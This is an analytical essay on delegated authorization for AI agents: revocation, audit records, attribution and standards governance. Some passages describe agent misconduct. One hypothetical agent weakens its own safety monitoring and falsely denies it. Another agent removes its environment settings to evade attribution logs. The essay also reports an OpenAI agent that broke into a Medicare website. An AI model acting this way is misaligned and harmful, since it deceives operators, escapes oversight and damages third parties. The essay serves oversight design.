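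Somebody still has to rank the risks, and ranking each action separately misses risks that add up. If an agent has to ask only about bookings over $200, it could make five bookings of $190 without asking. The service that sets the threshold would have to add up the bookings, and no single hotel can do that if the agent uses several. Hardt worries about the same problem with missions, which are described in words rather than dollars and can grow in small steps.

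Limits set in advance, such as those in AP2's mandates, avoid the interruption. The employee can consider a $200 limit once, without a half-finished booking waiting for her answer. But the limit doesn't specify what the agent should do when no room is within it, so even with a good limit, the agent needs to be able to either refuse the booking or ask her.

The remaining option is to let software judge. Anthropic's auto mode uses a model to review the coding agent's actions. In the company's tests on real activity, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user allowed. The second sample is small, and a 17% miss rate is high for irreversible actions. But nobody has published a comparable figure for people, and the model might still do better than a person who has been answering prompts all day. I would not rely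 on either alone for a $240 hotel booking.

 

### Permission that an agent infers

Prompt fatigue matters only if the agent recognizes that it needs permission. An operator might tell an agent to keep a long job running, and the agent might take this routine instruction as permission to weaken the safety monitoring that slows the job down. It might then falsely deny this when the operator asks.

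A confirmation prompt in an agent's own interface doesn't help if the agent believes it already has permission. In this case, the permission exists only in the agent's reading of its instructions. A recorded permission is a grant that a person or a policy approved and that another system can check. If a change to monitoring requires such a grant, that system will refuse an agent that has misread its instructions, however confident the agent is. Under the design by Liu and colleagues, the agent would have to propose the change first, and someone would see a sentence about weakening the monitoring before the change happened.

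That protection depends on where the operator puts the check. If an agent's credentials already allow it to change the monitoring, it never triggers a challenge, and its token would look like valid permission afterwards. The false denial is also a reason to keep the record out of the agent's control. Hardt's rule that an agent's words must be attributed to the agent applies to its account of what it did as well as its reasons for asking.

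## Withdrawing permission

Suppose the client cancels the meeting, and the employee no longer wants her assistant to use her calendar. She opens the calendar service's list of connected applications, if it provides one, and removes the assistant. The assistant might lose access at once or keep it for most of a day, depending on how long its tokens last and how the service checks them.

### How a permission ends

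The standards offer five main ways to end a permission:

| Method | Who can trigger it | Who has to act | Delay | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Nobody at the time, because the issuer sets it in advance | The service that receives the token | The rest of the token's life | Services MUST check it, but issuers choose the lifetime |
| Revocation endpoint | The client | The authorization server | None at that server, but up to the rest of the token's life elsewhere | For servers that offer it, MUST for refresh tokens and SHOULD for access tokens |
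| Introspection | Anyone who can revoke at the authorization server | The service, which has to ask | None, or as long as the service caches the answer | Optional |
| Security event signals | A system that learns of a change, such as an identity provider | Services that subscribe | The time to notice and deliver | Optional |
| Status list | The credential's issuer | The verifier, which has to fetch the list | The age of the verifier's copy | Optional |

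Expiry is the only way to withdraw permission that needs no message or lookup, since the service compares the expiry time in the token with its own clock. But the issuer has to guess in advance how long the permission should last. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026), an individual draft, requires the consent screen to show the requested duration, so the employee could see that guess before agreeing to it.

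An application can end a permission early by contacting the revocation endpoint, an address at the authorization server. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013) specified how this works in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009), with users who log out or uninstall an app in mind. The application sends the token and identifies itself, and the server checks that the token belongs to that application before canceling it. The RFC gives the employee no way to make this request herself, so if the assistant is the problem, she would be relying on it to cancel its own access. Her alternative is the calendar company's list of connected applications, but OAuth 2.1 only recommends providing one.

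Revoking one token doesn't necessarily revoke the others. When an application revokes a refresh token, a server that can revoke access tokens SHOULD also revoke all access tokens issued under the same grant (the same approval). When an application revokes an access token, the server MAY also revoke the refresh token. If it doesn't, the application can immediately use the refresh token to get a new access token.

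Many services check a token's signature and expiry time themselves without contacting the authorization server, so they continue to accept a token that the server has canceled. Lodderstedt and colleagues noted in 2013 that revoking a token immediately at such services would need an exchange of messages that nobody had yet standardized.

Two years later, *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardized a way for the service to check a token's status. The calendar service sends the token to the authorization server, which replies that it is active or inactive. If tokens can be revoked, the authorization server MUST check whether this one has been before it replies. To reduce traffic, the service MAY cache the reply, but it could then accept a token that the employee has just revoked. Richer suggests that highly sensitive services turn caching off.

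Security event signals can notify a service of changes, so it doesn't have to check for them. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation (2025) approved its Shared Signals Framework, which delivers security events between systems, and two specifications for the events. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP) (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines events that let a receiver reduce the access of "human or robotic users", among others. For example, the employer's identity provider could notify the calendar service that it has ended a session, and the service could then refuse a token that hasn't expired.

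Only subscribers get these messages. Under the AIMS draft (Kasselman et al.), any participant, including the agent, MAY subscribe. Subscribers that receive a signal MUST enforce the change "without undue delay" and MUST NOT keep using cached tokens that are no longer valid. A calendar service can therefore avoid these requirements by not subscribing. The draft also doesn't define "undue" in seconds or minutes.

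Vendors also need to agree on how to implement CAEP. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026), its working group decided on 15 September to revise the profile and restart reviews that take 75 days in total. The profile couldn't become final before December.

Verifiable credentials need a different method, because a hotel can check one without contacting the issuer. With a status list, the issuer publishes a long string of bits, and each credential contains the list's web address and the credential's position in the list. The hotel downloads the list and checks whether the bit at that position marks the credential as revoked. Because the list covers many credentials, the issuer doesn't learn which one the hotel is checking. W3C has a standard for these lists, but its credentials data model makes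 the status field optional.

The employee can't change her employer's status list, so she has to ask her employer to cancel a credential it issued. If she signed her agent's delegation, she is the issuer and can cancel it herself, but she needs somewhere to publish its status.

### What the delay allows

Suppose the assistant gets an access token at 9:55 and calls the calendar service once a second. The employee revokes its access at 10:00, and the authorization server immediately stops renewing its tokens. If the token lasts 60 minutes and the service checks it locally, the assistant keeps its access until 10:55 and makes 55 × 60 = 3,300 calls after the revocation.

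| Arrangement | Access ends | Calls after 10:00 |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, checked locally | 10:55 | 3,300 |
| 5-minute token from 9:55, checked locally | 10:00 | 0 |
| 5-minute token renewed just before 10:00, checked locally | 10:05 | About 300 |
| Introspection on every call | 10:00 | 0 |
| Introspection with answers cached for one minute | 10:01 at the latest | Up to 60 |
| 60-minute token obtained by exchange at 9:58 | 10:58 | 3,480 |

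The first five-minute result is a coincidence, because the token expires just as she revokes it. If she revokes at a random moment, a five-minute token stays valid for another 2.5 minutes on average, and a 60-minute token for another 30 minutes.

Introspection lets her stop the agent fastest, though there may be a delay while the authorization server's machines update each other. But it requires 3,600 queries an hour for this one agent, compared with 12 renewals for five-minute tokens. If the authorization server goes down, the calendar service must also either refuse everyone or accept tokens it can't check.

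Token lifetimes can be much longer than an hour. The sample access token in the ID-JAG draft lasts a day. A day-long token issued at 9:55 would allow 86,100 calls after 10:00 if the service checked it locally.

### Revocation along a chain

The last row of the table assumes that at 9:58 the assistant exchanged its token for one to use at the travel company. In RFC 8693, Jones and colleagues describe such an exchange as "a one-time event" that doesn't create "a tight linkage" between the two tokens. The original token's expiry may influence the new token's, but the new token can last longer. They write that passing on a revocation may be desirable, but leave this to each implementation.

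Introspection doesn't solve this problem by itself. If the travel company asks its authorization server about the token from 9:58, the server will reply that it is active, because the employee revoked a different token. The exchange may also have produced a refresh token, which could extend access well past 10:58.

RFC 7009's rule about tokens from the same grant might help when one authorization server issued both tokens, because its operator can treat the exchanged token as part of the original grant. But the RFC predates RFC 8693 and doesn't mention token exchange. It also doesn't require a travel company to cancel tokens when an employer's server cancels one.

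Kumar proposes stricter rules. An exchanged token MUST NOT expire later than the token it came from, so the assistant would lose access to the travel service by 10:55. Authorization servers SHOULD also support canceling everything derived from a root authorization, which here is the employee's original approval. But each implementer decides how to find the derived tokens, and services need to check for revocation only when their operators judge the risk high enough. For chains between organizations, Kumar points to the IETF's work on identity chaining. The draft's reference implementation, Grantex, is incomplete.

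Short lifetimes make this much less of a problem. If the travel company's token lasted one minute and came without a refresh token, a failure to pass on the revocation would allow at most 60 calls.

### Canceling a task or an application

The employee probably thinks of her permission as belonging to the work trip, not to a token. Several documents propose or ask for revocation in larger units:

| What a person might want to cancel | Available means |
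|---|---|
| One token | RFC 7009 |
| All access tokens from one approval | RFC 7009, as a SHOULD when the application revokes the refresh token |
| All tokens derived from one approval through exchanges | A SHOULD in Kumar's draft |
| All of one user's tokens at an authorization server | Parecki's expired draft |
| All of one application's tokens | No standard request |
| All permissions for one task | No standard request |

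Chen and colleagues give the example of Bob, who sells his house and wants to revoke the home hub's access to every device with a single action. OAuth has no standard request to cancel all of Bob's tokens or all of the hub's, so he depends on whatever each company has built. Chen and colleagues also want permissions to end automatically when a task does. For example, a desktop agent asked to clean up a downloads folder would lose access to the folder once it finished.

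One proposal, *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), comes close to the request for all of Bob's tokens. It lets an identity provider or a security tool tell an authorization server to cancel all of a user's tokens and make the user sign in again. This would suit an employer that thinks someone has broken into an employee's account, but it would be too broad for a canceled meeting, because it would also disconnect every other application the employee had connected through that server. Parecki last revised the draft in February 2026, and it expired in August.

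Canceling by task is harder, because one trip may involve the calendar company, the travel company and the expense system, each with its own authorization server. All three would need to recognize the same task identifier and agree on who may cancel it. A shared identifier would also let them link their records of the employee's activities. Within one organization, an employer could get much of the benefit by asking for separate approval for each task and using root revocation as Kumar describes, though employees would see more consent screens.

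### Short-lived credentials instead of revocation

Kasselman and colleagues write that short-lived credentials provide "an alternative to explicit revocation mechanisms". The provisioning service ends an agent's access by not renewing its credential, and no other service has to subscribe to signals or look anything up.

Letting short-lived access tokens expire withdraws an agent's permission only if renewal stops when the human says stop. RFC 7009 (Lodderstedt et al.) suggests short-lived access tokens as a design option, but combines them with refresh tokens, which compliant servers MUST be able to revoke. Revoking the refresh token stops the renewals, and the short lifetime limits what the agent can do before its last access token expires.

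AIMS doesn't connect the two in this way for an agent's own credential. The finance department's travel desk agent could pass the provisioning service's checks at every renewal while correcting the wrong people's expenses. If the department's stop button isn't connected to the provisioning service, an agent that should have stopped at 10:00 could renew a five-minute credential 84 times by 17:00 and, at one call a second, make 25,200 calls.

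Ending the agent's credential is also the wrong response when a single employee withdraws permission, because that credential identifies the agent and hundreds of colleagues may be using it. Her permission for the agent to use her calendar is in a separate OAuth token, which somebody still has to revoke or refuse to renew.

The claim is reasonable for shutting down an entire agent on a platform its employer controls, if the employer has connected the stop button. Short lifetimes reduce the delay in withdrawing one person's permission, but they don't replace revocation.

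### The theft of Drift's tokens

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chatbot that the software firm Salesloft owns and companies use on their websites. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. According to The Record, investigators found that someone had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June, and that the attacker took customers' tokens from Drift's cloud environment.

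Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, published Google's account of the thefts. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published its own timeline. Together they give these dates:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 August | Earliest known misuse of Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 9 August | The attackers use separate Drift Email tokens to read email in a few Google Workspace accounts |
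| 12 August | The attackers enter Cloudflare's Salesforce account |
| 17 August | The attackers copy the text of Cloudflare's support cases |
| 18 August | Latest misuse in Google's first report |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens |
| 23 August | The two companies notify Cloudflare |
| 25 August | Cloudflare disables Drift's user account and revokes its client credentials |
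| 28 August | Google confirms the misuse of the email tokens and reports that it has revoked them |

The attackers had the Salesforce tokens for at least ten days, and the tokens were revoked two days after the last misuse in Google's report. Most of this delay seems to have occurred because the theft went unnoticed. Customers could revoke the tokens themselves, as Workday did after it learned of the problem on 23 August, but they first needed a reason to. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that on 20 August Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift without telling them that tokens had been stolen.

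Shorter access tokens might not have helped much. On 17 August, the attackers logged in to Cloudflare's account at 11:11:23, copied the cases in just over three minutes, and deleted the record of the copying job at 11:15:42. The visit took four minutes and 19 seconds, so a five-minute token could have lasted through it. An attacker with a refresh token could also have obtained new access tokens for the earlier visits.

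The case also shows why it matters which tokens a revocation covers. Salesloft and Salesforce canceled all of one application's Salesforce tokens at once. They didn't need a standard revocation request because Salesforce controls access to its own service. This didn't cancel the email tokens at Google. Google reported revoking those eight days later, after its investigators found that the attackers had used them too.

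Revocation also did not recover the data. The attackers were looking for more credentials, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the copied support cases, where customers had pasted them. It found no suspicious use of the tokens but had to replace each one. RFC 7009 could not have covered this part of the problem, since Lodderstedt and colleagues state that they did not generally intend it as a defense against token theft.

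### Revoking, stopping and undoing

When the employee says "stop", she may want to end the assistant's access, stop its work, or reverse what it has already done. OAuth's revocation standards cover only ending access.

An agent that loses its calendar token keeps running. It can use its other tokens, such as one for the expense system, and still has any appointments it has already read. It may not recognize the calendar service's refusal as an instruction to stop. Richer recommends that an authorization server not explain why a token is inactive, so the calendar service can't tell from the server's answer whether the token expired or the employee withdrew it. An agent with a general instruction to finish the trip might ask for a new token or try another way to get the information.

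AIMS goes a little further than OAuth. An agent that subscribes to security signals SHOULD reduce its access when it receives a relevant one, for example by ending local sessions, discarding cached tokens, or checking the policy again before it continues. But a hijacked or badly built agent might ignore the signal. The dependable way to stop an agent is to shut it down on the machine where it runs. The platform's operator controls that machine, so the employee can shut the agent down only if the operator gives her a way to do it.

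Stopping another company's agent is even harder. A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, lets one agent ask another to cancel a task, but the second agent can reply that the task can't be canceled. The employee's assistant could send this request to the travel company's agent and learn that that agent has already paid for the hotel.

None of these revocation methods reverses a completed action. Whether the employee gets her money back depends on the hotel's cancellation policy, the card network's rules for disputes, or the law. An expense system may let an administrator correct a claim, but nobody can undo the assistant's disclosure of a client's name to an outsider.

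Revoking too early can make an action harder to undo. If the assistant has booked a refundable flight and the employee cancels all its permissions, it can no longer cancel the flight. She would do better to withdraw its permission to make new bookings, let it cancel the existing ones, and then end the rest of its access. CAEP's events allow a receiver to reduce access as well as end it, but RFC 7009 has no request to remove one scope from a token and keep the others.

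## Reconstructing who did what

Withdrawing an agent's permission prevents further bookings, but somebody may still have to explain one it has already made. Suppose the employee told her assistant to find a hotel near the client's office for at most $200. The assistant passed the job to the travel company's agent, which booked a nonrefundable suite for $340 and paid through the employer's payment service. The employer now wants to know which agent made the mistake and who should cover the extra $140.

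### What a required log entry contains

The July 2026 version of the AIMS draft makes logging mandatory. Kasselman and colleagues require each deployment to keep durable, tamper-evident records of its authorization decisions, and they list the minimum contents. The payment service's entry for the hotel might look like this:

| Required field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| The authenticated agent | The travel company's agent |
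| The user or system it acts for, if any | The employee |
| The resource or tool | The employer's payment service |
| The action requested and the decision | Payment to the Station Hotel, allowed |
| The time and a transaction or request identifier | 2 December, 14:03, request 7f3a |
| Any security check or risk rating that influenced the decision | The agent's credential was current |
| Any revocation or other remedy, and its cause | None |

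The employer can tell from this entry which agent paid, for whom, and that the payment service allowed it. The entry may not show the permission behind the payment, because the token's scope isn't a required field. But the log has to cover authorization decisions generally, so the employer could look up the decision to issue the token if the two systems use an identifier that connects their entries.

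The log entry might omit the amount, because "action requested" could mean a payment of $340 or just a payment. It also omits the assistant, since it records only the agent that made the request. Kasselman and colleagues recommend, but don't require, that operators be able to reconstruct the whole chain of a task, including calls between services. The recommendation refers to operators rather than users, so the employee might have to ask three companies for their logs.

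None of the required fields covers her instruction. The employer can't tell from the log whether she set a limit of $200, whether her assistant passed it on, or why the travel company's agent chose the suite. Perhaps the cheaper rooms had sold out, or the hotel's description misled the model. Tamper-evidence would reveal whether someone had changed an entry later, but it wouldn't supply this missing information.

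The log also doesn't show who must pay. Flanagan thinks liability may be the most compelling reason to identify agents, and asks who is responsible when an agent exceeds a trip's budget. Knowing which companies were involved would help the employer make a claim, but the outcome would depend on its contracts with them and on the law.

### Linking an instruction to a payment

The AUDIT proposal (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability) is meant to fill some of these gaps. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives an example very close to the overspend. A user asks for a cheap flight, and her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's. She gets a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. Without linked records, she can't tell which of the three agents was at fault, so she doesn't know whom to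 ask for a refund.

Their design has each participant record its own part of the work. It proposes four types of record:

| Record | What it captures | On the work trip |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, approvals, refusals, and conversations between agents | The employee asks for a hotel for at most $200 |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, with its scope and limits | The assistant hands the booking to the travel company's agent |
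| Authorization transition | Grants, approvals, narrowing, revocation and expiry | The travel company's agent gets a token for `travel.pay` |
| Action | What happened where the action took effect | The payment service pays the hotel |

The participants also pass along an audit context, which they could put in an access token or in the headers of a web request. It contains a trace identifier shared by the whole task and a reference to the event that came before. In the format that Kühlewind and Birkholz use for illustration, the payment might produce this record:

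```json
{
  "event_id": "act-456",
  "trace_id": "trip-0412",
  "parent_id": "del-789",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-02T14:03:00Z",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "travel-agent" },
  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user", "id": "employee" },
  "action": {
    "type": "api_call",
    "target": "pay.employer.example",
    "operation": "create_payment"
  },
  "delegation_chain": ["employee", "assistant", "travel-agent"],
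  "authorization": {
    "scope": ["travel.pay"],
    "expires_at": "2026-12-02T15:00:00Z"
  }
}
```

An investigator would start here and follow `parent_id` back to the delegation record, and from there to the employee's instruction. If the $200 limit appears in her instruction but not in anything the assistant sent, the assistant probably dropped it. If the assistant did send it, the travel company's agent is more likely at fault. These linked records are much more useful than a log of separate events, although the illustrative record has no field for the amount. The field names are placeholders, and most of the formats are still on a list of proposed work.

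The same records would help with more routine questions. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a purchasing agent that works for weeks while its permissions change. The ordered transition records would let an auditor work out what the agent was allowed to do on a particular day. Their other example is an assistant that gives a user's address to a delivery company. The records would let the user check who received her address.

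The design is for investigations after the event. Using the records to stop an agent mid-task may be possible, but is outside the draft's scope.

### Attestations and receipts

A record is weak evidence if the company that wrote it could have invented it. The architecture has two optional ways to strengthen such a record, both based on other IETF work.

An attestation is evidence about where a record came from. The simplest kind is a signature by the software that wrote the record. A stronger kind uses remote attestation, in which an independent verifier checks evidence about which program was running and how its operator had configured it. An attested record from the travel company would show that its approved booking software produced it, rather than an employee writing it by hand.

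A transparency receipt shows that a signed record was in an append-only log by a given time. The company submits the record, and the log's operator returns the receipt. If the assistant's supplier had registered its delegation record on 2 December, it couldn't have added the $200 limit after the complaint and claimed the limit had always been there.

Neither method ensures that a record's contents are true. An approved program can accurately record a language model's explanation for choosing the suite, but the explanation may be wrong. An agent can also omit something before anyone signs or registers the record. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore treat the agent as untrusted and want services to record requests as they observe them, without relying on the agent's account.

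The draft is less consistent about who keeps the records. One passage says that the accountability properties require an independent auditing service, while others let an agent's operator run its own audit store or have the agent's host process do the recording. Keeping the records in-house is cheaper and may be good enough for finding honest mistakes. In a dispute over $140, though, the travel company would keep the evidence about its own agent. Registering records promptly would limit later changes, but it wouldn't help with records the company never made. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened or with participants who all collude.

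### One refusal and a second attempt

Mirja Kühlewind and Henk Birkholz announced the architecture on an IETF mailing list on 19 May 2026. They wanted a new working group, and the first step is usually a "birds of a feather" (BoF) session, where participants discuss whether the IETF should take up the work. Kühlewind (2026) requested one in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* and expected about 100 people. The IETF received the request on 22 May and declined it on 6 July, according to its history of the request, which gives no reason.

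Before Kühlewind's request went in, Birkholz (2026), in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, passed on a comment from Thomas Fossati. Fossati saw "quite a lot of overlap" between the proposal and at least four existing groups: OAuth, WIMSE, RATS (remote attestation) and SCITT (transparency receipts). He called the overlap "both good and bad" and suggested showing those groups the proposal. The request listed the same four and added two groups that work on web protocols and on authenticating bots.

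In the same email thread, Brooks (2026) asked how users, agents and services would prove their identities. Kühlewind replied that the group would rely on identifiers from other groups, and she added a sentence to the proposed charter to make clear that the group would not define new ones. That narrowed the overlap with WIMSE, but the proposal would still need extensions to HTTP and perhaps OAuth, and the groups responsible for those standards would want to be consulted.

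The overlap seems hard to avoid, since the design deliberately combines existing parts. The only entirely new item in the request was a data model for the records. Unlike token formats, it would connect the employee's instruction to the payment.

Kieran Sweeney, who is building a product for delegating credentials, objected that many consumer agents will use shops that have no OAuth authorization server and recognize a customer only by a browser cookie. Sweeney asked for a receipt format that would work at such shops, and for guidance on chains where some steps use cookies or API keys. Kühlewind (2026) answered that composing such chains was out of scope but that the architecture should also work with other authorization methods. The problem is serious for consumers because, if the hotel's site receives only the employee's cookie, its own record will name her and leave out the agent.

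The IETF held an AUDIT session in San Francisco in November 2026, at IETF 127. According to the IETF's agenda, the architecture got ten minutes, and three speakers had five minutes each for use cases:

- Jonathan Rosenberg on end users;
- Warren Kumari on companies that set up cloud services;
- Nick Steele on auditing audio and text.

The agenda excluded presentations of solution drafts and set aside half an hour for open discussion of the scope and charter. Such a session can show whether people support a new group, but the IETF's steering group decides whether to create one.

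### Telling an engineer from an agent in a cloud log

A company that controls both its employees' computers and its cloud accounts doesn't have to wait for a shared format. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) presents a demonstration for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, involving coding agents that run on an engineer's laptop and use the engineer's access. If such an agent deletes stored files, the AWS log attributes the deletion to the engineer unless extra information is supplied.

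The demonstration uses a new AWS feature that copies statements from a company's identity provider into the log. With Steele's program installed, it works as follows:

1. The agent runs an AWS command, which asks Steele's program for credentials.
2. The program looks for settings that coding agents leave when they start other software. Claude Code, for example, sets `CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID`, and Codex sets `CODEX_THREAD_ID`.
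3. The program reports what it found to the identity provider. It proves that it is the genuine program with a key in the Mac's secure hardware, which other applications can't use.
4. The identity provider issues a signed token that names the engineer, the agent and the agent's session.
5. AWS accepts the token and writes these details into its log.

In shortened form, part of Steele's sample entry looks like this:

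```json
{
  "onBehalfOf": { "subject": "aidan", "subjectType": "user" },
  "transactionContext": {
    "IdentityProvider": {
      "agent": "amp",
      "agent_session": "T-01a23088...",
      "device_serial": "J67WRH06T2",
      "agent_evidence": "env"
    }
  }
}
```

The session identifier may be the most useful part of this entry. An investigator could use it to find the conversation in which the engineer gave the instruction, and so learn what the engineer wanted as well as what the agent did.

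The evidence is stronger for some parts than for others. The key in secure hardware supports the claim that an unmodified copy of the program sent the report. The name of the agent and its session come from the agent's own settings, as indicated by `env` (for "environment"). Steele calls the detection "best-effort" and explains that a malicious agent could start the command with those settings removed and hide its connection to the process. The genuine program would then report that it had found no agent.

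An entry that names an agent is therefore fairly good evidence that one was involved, but an entry without one doesn't prove that a human typed the command. This is probably fine for finding out why some files disappeared, because most agents have no reason to hide. It is riskier as a security control. Steele suggests that a company could let engineers open certain files and refuse the same request from their agents. An agent determined to finish its task would then have a reason to remove the settings.

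Steele also says that AI wrote all of the code and that he hasn't reviewed it closely. The code shows that attribution is possible with current tools, but a company would need to do more work before relying on it.

### Logging and oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, avoid trusting it too readily, override its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

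The Act classifies systems mostly by use. An agent that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk, while one that books hotels normally wouldn't, even if it can spend a lot of money. Under the 2024 text, the two articles apply from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively, so later amendments may have changed the original dates.

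| | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | AIMS draft, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of logs | Events relevant to risk and monitoring, with a fixed list only for remote biometric identification | Seven kinds of information |
| Minimum time to keep them | Six months | Set by each deployment |
| A person can intervene | Required by design | Optional for the authorization server to ask |
| A person can stop the system | Required | No stop button for users |

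The AIMS list is more specific about authorization, and a company could use it toward meeting Article 12. The list would do little for Article 14, which concerns what a person can understand and do while the system runs. Neither AIMS nor the AUDIT proposal claims to satisfy the Act. Kasselman and colleagues leave compliance criteria out of scope because those criteria vary by organization, industry and jurisdiction. The proposed AUDIT charter that Birkholz circulated states that the group "will not define auditing policies or compliance frameworks". The architecture draft mentions US accounting law and EU payment rules as reasons to keep better records, but doesn't map its records to the requirements of either.

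### What the records reveal about people

Records that would settle the hotel dispute could also expose more about the employee than any one company in the transaction needs to know. They could let services link her activities and, as Flanagan points out, may reveal her purposes as well as her actions. A browsing history might show that she visited several airline sites, while her instructions to an agent might show that she needs a flight that suits a medical condition, has a certain budget, and wants to attend a job interview without her employer finding out.

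An AUDIT interaction record could contain such an instruction. Kühlewind and Birkholz also warn that, from the audit context alone, a company receiving it could learn roughly how large a task is, which parties took part earlier, and how the work is organized. They note that people already use similar data from ordinary tracing systems to profile accounts and plan attacks.

The drafts offer several ways to reduce the exposure:

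| Measure | What it hides | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer personal details in tokens | Details the service doesn't need | Whatever the service does need |
| Opaque tokens, which a service must look up | The contents, from anyone who only sees the token | The authorization server learns when services look it up |
| A separate identifier for each service | The link between a person's dealings with different services | Someone must be able to match the identifiers for an audit |
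| Identifiers encrypted for a chosen auditor | The link, from everyone else | The auditor can follow the whole chain |
| A hash in the transparency log instead of the text | The conversation | The fact that something happened at that time |

Kasselman and colleagues recommend the first two and also require that the user's identity not reach unrelated services. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose the other three. Unless the record includes random data, a hash can reveal a short instruction, because anyone who guesses the instruction can calculate its hash and compare it with the recorded one.

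These measures address much of Flanagan's worry that hotels and clinics could link their records about the employee. They do less to protect her from anyone who can link all the records. If the employer holds the key that matches the identifiers, it can investigate the $340 suite, but it can also read about the job interview. Giving the key to an outside auditor would protect her better but slow the investigation. The AIMS draft also requires each audit event to name the user when the agent acts for one, and leaves the retention period up to the deployment. A strict limit on retention would probably protect her more than any change to the token format.

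Flanagan proposes starting with the purpose of the identification. A hotel that wants to serve agents efficiently may only need to know that it is dealing with software. An employer that has to settle a disputed bill needs much more information, but that doesn't mean the hotel should get it too.

### An agent that never signed in

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another Australian agency, then turned to the Medicare site.

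OpenAI said in an email quoted by Information Age that the agent ran commands on the server by submitting them through the site's public reporting page, which didn't require signing in. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes the prime minister as saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage".

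| Date in 2026, Australian Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent breaks into the site |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's security team finds the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |

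The identity and delegation standards barely applied here. The agent didn't ask for a token, so no authorization server could refuse it, and no user saw a consent screen. If the site had kept the log that AIMS requires, it would have had no authenticated agent to record in the first field. A rule that agents must identify themselves to public websites would have helped only if this agent had obeyed it.

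OpenAI's staff found the incident in the company's own records while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so keeping records of what agents do was clearly worthwhile. But only OpenAI could search them, and it documented the break-in up to 54 days after it happened. The company then took at least another 29 days to tell the agency. Better identifiers might have sped up the search, but they wouldn't have shortened the second delay, because OpenAI already knew about the break-in by then.

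Kasselman and colleagues require logs that let someone reconstruct an agent's behavior, but they don't require the operator to review them by any deadline or to warn an outsider whom its agent has harmed. The security signals in their draft go to systems that have subscribed, and a government agency has no reason to subscribe to signals from a company whose agents it never authorized. OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Information Age reports that the news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator nine days after that email.

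## Who writes the standards

The AIMS draft doesn't require an agent's operator to warn outsiders whom the agent has harmed. The draft could have included such a rule, and the working group that now controls the text could still add one. Many of the consent screens, log fields and stop buttons that other specifications leave optional could also have been required, and still could be. A few organizations make these choices, and they have quite different rules about who can take part and who decides.

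### Taking part and deciding

| Organization | Who may take part | Cost | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | Anyone, as an individual | Free by email, with a fee for meetings | Working group chairs judge whether there is rough consensus, then a steering group approves |
| W3C | Anyone in a community group, but mainly member organizations and invited experts in a working group | Free for community groups, with membership fees that vary by organization and country | The working group, after a review by W3C's members |
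| OpenID Foundation | Anyone who signs an agreement about intellectual property | Free to contribute, with dues for members | The working group, then a vote of the members |
| MCP | Anyone | Free | Maintainers, with two Lead Maintainers having the final say |

The IETF has no members, and anyone can join the OAuth mailing list and object to a draft. To settle a technical question, a chair asks whether the group has dealt with the serious objections instead of counting votes, so one person with a good argument can hold up a draft that many companies support.

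The W3C community groups developing agent protocols and WebMCP are free and open to anyone. They have less power than the working groups, which write W3C's standards and draw most of their participants from organizations that pay membership fees.

Anyone can also propose a change to MCP. Under the process that Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced in July 2025, the contributor finds a sponsor and takes the proposal through draft, review and implementation. Core Maintainers meet every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals. The two Lead Maintainers appoint and remove the Core Maintainers and can veto any decision, though they are expected to explain their reasons publicly. The governance rules call the Lead Maintainers' role by its traditional open-source name, "Benevolent Dictator for Life".

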